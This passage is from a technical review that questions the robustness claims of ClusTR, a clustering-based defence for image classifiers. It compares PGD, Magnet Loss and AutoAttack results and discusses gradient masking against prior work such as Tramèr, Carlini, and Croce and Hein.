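If the network already chose the nearest mean, replacing its last layer with a nearest-mean rule would change almost nothing. Some of the discrepancy may come from the conditions under which collapse occurs. Complete collapse requires prolonged training, although the trend appears earlier, according to *MahaVar* (2026). It also occurs on training images and does not carry over to test images. But 21.6% is only about twice the accuracy of guessing, and class means should do much better on features from which a single linear layer gets 95%. Perhaps k-means ran on all the classes together, so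 some clusters contained more than one class. It would have been more informative to test with the mean of each class's training features as its centre.

An ordinary network with collapsed features is already close to the kind of classifier that ClusTR is meant to produce, yet PGD defeats it. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG, an older type of network, for 400 epochs. They tested training images, whose features started out in tight clusters. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the clusters, but after PGD with a budget of 8/255, the features pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the wrong class. When the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, every attack succeeded.

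The trouble seems to arise late in the network. Su and colleagues also built nearest-centre classifiers from the early layers of ordinary networks, and these still labelled about 40% of the adversarial examples correctly. However, the attacks targeted the full network, so this result doesn't show how well the early layers would withstand an attack aimed at them.

Recent papers draw different lessons from neural collapse. *CÆNL* (2026) cites these experiments as a reason to test robustness separately, because compact features on clean images do not establish whether a network is robust. Two other papers propose arrangements of features meant to protect a network against attacks. *3D-ANC* (2025) trains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds to place their class centres at equal angles, as in neural collapse. *CCAR* (2026) argues against that arrangement because it spreads information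 across all the feature dimensions. Its method confines the information to separate blocks, with nearly inactive regions between them to absorb perturbations.

Tight clusters on clean images therefore can't be the whole explanation for ClusTR's 49%. Fine-tuning with Magnet Loss may also make the features less sensitive to small changes in the image, which would be a real gain in robustness. Or the new prediction rule may make PGD less effective, since PGD computes its gradients through that rule. ClusTR changes both the features and the rule, so the table cannot separate their effects. One could apply the soft rule to a collapsed ordinary network, with its class means as centres, and run PGD again. If robust accuracy rose well above zero, the rule would explain at least part of the effect.

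## How strong the attacks were, and what they leave uncertain

Robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on true robustness, and without certified radii for photographs there is no lower limit. The upper limit can be far too high if a defence causes gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The usual check is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, but even this often misses the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences, although the inventors of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The new attacks required no new techniques, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better choice of loss.

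### The attack on Magnet Loss

Alfarra and colleagues cite this work and built their own adaptive attack. They ran PGD with Magnet Loss in place of cross-entropy, for 100 steps with ten restarts and the usual budget of 8/255. This lowered the robust accuracy of ClusTR with QTRADES from 74.04% to 66.52% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.75% to 78.79% on SVHN. They call the drop "rather marginal", since the accuracy of other defences has fallen close to zero under tailored attacks, and they point out that their network still performs much better than its rivals.

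On CIFAR-10, standard PGD lowered accuracy by 17.0 points from its natural level and the Magnet Loss attack lowered it by 24.5, so standard PGD missed at least three in ten of the pictures that the network could be made to misclassify with the same number of steps and restarts. On SVHN it missed more than a third. The Magnet Loss attack probably missed some as well. The two attacks may also have succeeded on partly different pictures, in which case the network classified fewer than 66.52% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under both.

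In the preprint, Alfarra and colleagues report this attack only for the combined method. The main evidence that clustering protects a network without adversarial training is plain ClusTR's result of 47.76%, which was measured only against standard PGD.

### Why the two attacks disagree

It is odd that the two attacks gave such different results. Let a be the sum of the exponentials for the centres of the right class, b the sum for all other centres, and ℓ = log(a/b) the log-odds of the right class. If p is the probability of the right class, the cross-entropy and its gradient are

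CE = log(1 + exp(−ℓ)),  ∇CE = −(1 − p) ∇ℓ

Magnet Loss is {α − ℓ′}₊, where ℓ′ is the same log-odds with only the image's own cluster counted in a, so both attacks try to lower nearly the same quantity. The factor 1 − p makes the cross-entropy gradient smaller, but this shouldn't matter because PGD with an l-infinity budget uses only the gradient's sign. The two attacks should take the same steps from the same starting point if one of the class's two centres contributes almost all of a and the Magnet Loss is above zero.

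The class's second centre and rounding may each explain some of the difference. These networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, so p rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. In a typical implementation, that removes the part of the gradient that leads away from the right class. At still larger log-odds, the rest of the gradient also rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

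In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value in a ResNet-18 trained by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, although it changes none of the network's decisions. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.67% under an attack that used cross-entropy, but 41.16% under one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

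It is uncertain whether ClusTR's gradients vanished in the same way. On CIFAR-10, training stops raising a picture's log-odds once they reach the margin of 12.5. The other classes then have a combined probability of about 1 in 270,000, which single precision can easily represent. The gradient would vanish only for pictures well beyond the margin, and Alfarra and colleagues don't report how many there are. One could find out by counting the zeros in the gradients, as Croce and Hein did.

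The Magnet Loss attack could stall for a different reason. Once ℓ′ exceeds α, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point and ten restarts amount to ten samples of random noise. Alfarra and colleagues do not state whether they removed this cut-off for the attack. If they kept it, the 66.52% may include pictures on which the attack never moved, and the figure deserves less trust than if they removed it. This attack did more damage than cross-entropy, which is some evidence that the cut-off didn't weaken it much, but it could also mean that cross-entropy stalled even more often.

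Another weakness is that Magnet Loss leaves out the second cluster of the right class. If an attacker moves a picture's features from one "dog" cluster to the other, and the loss still measures distance from the first, the loss can rise a great deal while the network's answer remains "dog". Tramèr and colleagues recommend avoiding losses in which a higher value does not always mean a stronger attack.

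### Larger budgets

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the combined method with other budgets. The table gives its accuracy in percent after 100 steps of standard PGD.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.03 | 95.06 | 69.25 |
| 2/255 | 81.54 | 87.47 | 59.77 |
| 8/255 | 74.04 | 84.75 | 52.40 |
| 16/255 | 57.05 | 80.00 | 33.25 |
| 25.5/255 | 34.98 | 71.45 | 17.65 |

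The ClusTR paper takes these results as a sign that the network's robustness is not limited to one budget. But the SVHN results are hard to believe. With a budget of 25.5/255, an attack can change every pixel value by up to a tenth of the full scale, yet the network still labels 71.45% of the pictures correctly. TRADES, the best rival method on SVHN, labelled only 55.28% correctly with a budget less than a third as large.

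Tramèr and colleagues treat such results as a warning. One defence they examined had withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 25/255, which they call unreasonably large, and they took this as evidence that the attacks were inadequate. Their own attack cut that defence's accuracy to below 5% with a budget of 8/255. Another defence kept nearly 40% accuracy with a budget of half the full scale, which could only be due to gradient masking, because a budget that large is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. A budget of 25.5/255 is too small to support such a firm conclusion about ClusTR, and Alfarra and colleagues did not test a budget that was large enough.

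The shape of the decline is also suspicious. On SVHN, accuracy falls by 7.6 points over the first two steps of budget but by only 2.7 over the next six. We would expect this if PGD quickly broke the pictures with uncertain predictions and stalled on the confident ones. It could also happen if a small group of pictures lay close to the decision boundary and the rest lay far from it.

The extra PGD steps also don't show whether the attack found all the adversarial examples that exist. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy on SVHN by just 0.01 points at the usual perturbation budget, but an attack stops improving either when there are no more examples to find or when it has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress anyway, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

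### Attacks that do not need the network's gradients

In their 2019 guidelines for testing defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend larger budgets and two kinds of attack that can expose gradient masking. A gradient-free attack changes the picture, checks the network's output and keeps the changes that help. A transfer attack makes adversarial examples for a different network and tries them on the defended one. Both use less information than PGD, so if either does better, PGD's gradients are probably misleading.

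Alfarra and colleagues report neither kind. For comparison, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) includes PGD with up to 500 steps, a gradient-free attack, and plots of the loss around individual pictures. The plots show how the loss changes along the gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. A smooth surface suggests that attacks can rely on the gradient.

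### What AutoAttack did to other defences

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test defences without tuning anything. It consists of four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- The first is a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it continues from the best point so far.
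- The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are a network's class scores before it turns them into probabilities. The basic DLR loss divides the gap between the right class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
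- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- Square Attack is a gradient-free random search with 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but one of the 49 cases without randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

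Several of these defences resemble ClusTR. Mao and colleagues combined the triplet loss with adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues restricted the features in a network's hidden layers. Pang and colleagues trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which pulls each class's features towards a fixed centre, and their classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are variants of adversarial training that had seemed much more robust than the original. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The last row comes from Croce and Hein's online list, *AutoAttack* (2020).

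| Defence | Natural | Robust, as first reported | Robust under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with pre-training | 87.11 | 57.4 | 54.92 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Mao and colleagues | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Free adversarial training | 86.11 | 46.19 | 41.47 |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
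| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Centre loss alone | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
| Jin and Rinard | 90.84 | 71.22 | 1.35 |

The methods Alfarra and colleagues used for comparison lost two to five points. The defences that shape features did well or badly depending largely on whether they also used adversarial training.

The centre loss is the most instructive case because its prediction rule is so close to ClusTR's. Tramèr and colleagues found that the winning class typically scored near 0 and the others near −200. When these scores are turned into probabilities, those of the losing classes are too small for single precision to represent. Dividing the scores by a constant reduced robust accuracy from 24% to 18%, which was a worrying sign because rescaling should not affect a sound attack. They then dropped the probabilities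 and moved the picture's features directly towards each wrong centre in turn by minimising the squared distance, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Croce and Hein found an even larger contrast on the version without adversarial training, where robust accuracy was 89.48% under their cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under their DLR attack.

The same direct attack would be easy to run on ClusTR, because each CIFAR-10 picture has 18 wrong centres and the squared distance to a centre has no exponential or cut-off.

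Like Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, ClusTR with QTRADES has high natural accuracy and very high PGD accuracy. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy was 71.40% under the cross-entropy attack but 37.54% under DLR. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports signs of gradient masking in both methods, and also in a network that suffered catastrophic overfitting during FGSM training. Like FGSM training, QTRADES uses single-step attacks, and it computes them through the same soft rule that may weaken PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak.

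These results don't settle how robust ClusTR is. Changing the attack's loss defeated the centre-loss defence but lowered the accuracy of ClusTR with QTRADES by only 7.5 points, which is a real difference if the Magnet Loss attack worked properly. The combined method also includes some adversarial training, and QTRADES alone kept about 43% accuracy under PGD. A true accuracy in the thirties or forties of percent would fit the record of similar defences, but this is a guess based on other networks. There is more reason to doubt plain ClusTR, because the most similar defences without adversarial training ended near zero.

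### How unusual the result would be

Croce and Hein's list has no entry for ClusTR. They stopped maintaining its CIFAR tables in September 2021 and now refer readers to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites the ClusTR preprint.

The highest robust accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 list is 65.88%, from a much larger network trained on additional data. Without additional data, the best is 57.20%, and the best ResNet-18 has 43.21%. ClusTR with QTRADES uses a ResNet-18 and no additional data, yet even its 66.52% would have topped the list. On CIFAR-100, the best entry has 36.88%, compared with 52.40% for the combined method under standard PGD. Gains this large are possible, but the two highest figures that other researchers had reported on the CIFAR-10 list, 71.22% and 68.7%, were among those that fell sharply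 when retested.

The gain from clustering is also much larger than in later work. Adding ClusTR to QTRADES raised robust accuracy by about 30 points under PGD, while the clustering penalty of Bai and colleagues raised it by only about one point under AutoAttack. The two methods cluster differently, so the comparison is only rough.

A good result under AutoAttack would support the claim that ClusTR is robust but not prove it. One defence that deliberately scrambles gradients kept 18.50% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, but a longer run of Square Attack on 500 pictures reduced this to 8.0%. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes two more defences, CAAA and SODEF, against which gradient-free attacks were stronger than AutoAttack's gradient-based ones. RobustBench accepts only defences whose gradients are generally not zero, according to a copy of its documentation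 on Ecosyste.ms, so ClusTR might not qualify if its gradients vanish for many pictures. RobustBench also welcomes adaptive attacks from outside researchers.

### From the preprint to the published version

Alfarra and colleagues narrowed their claims between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that ClusTR, combined with adversarial training that needs little compute, improved the state of the art in robustness by 16% to 29% across the three datasets. They left this out of the published abstract, and in the discussion they decline to claim robustness against anything beyond PGD, although AutoAttack had by then been available for over a year.

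Even this narrower claim depends on the loss that PGD uses. The gain on CIFAR-10 is 16.8 points when PGD uses cross-entropy. With the Magnet Loss attack, which is also a form of PGD, the lead over the best rival's published figure shrinks to 9.3 points.
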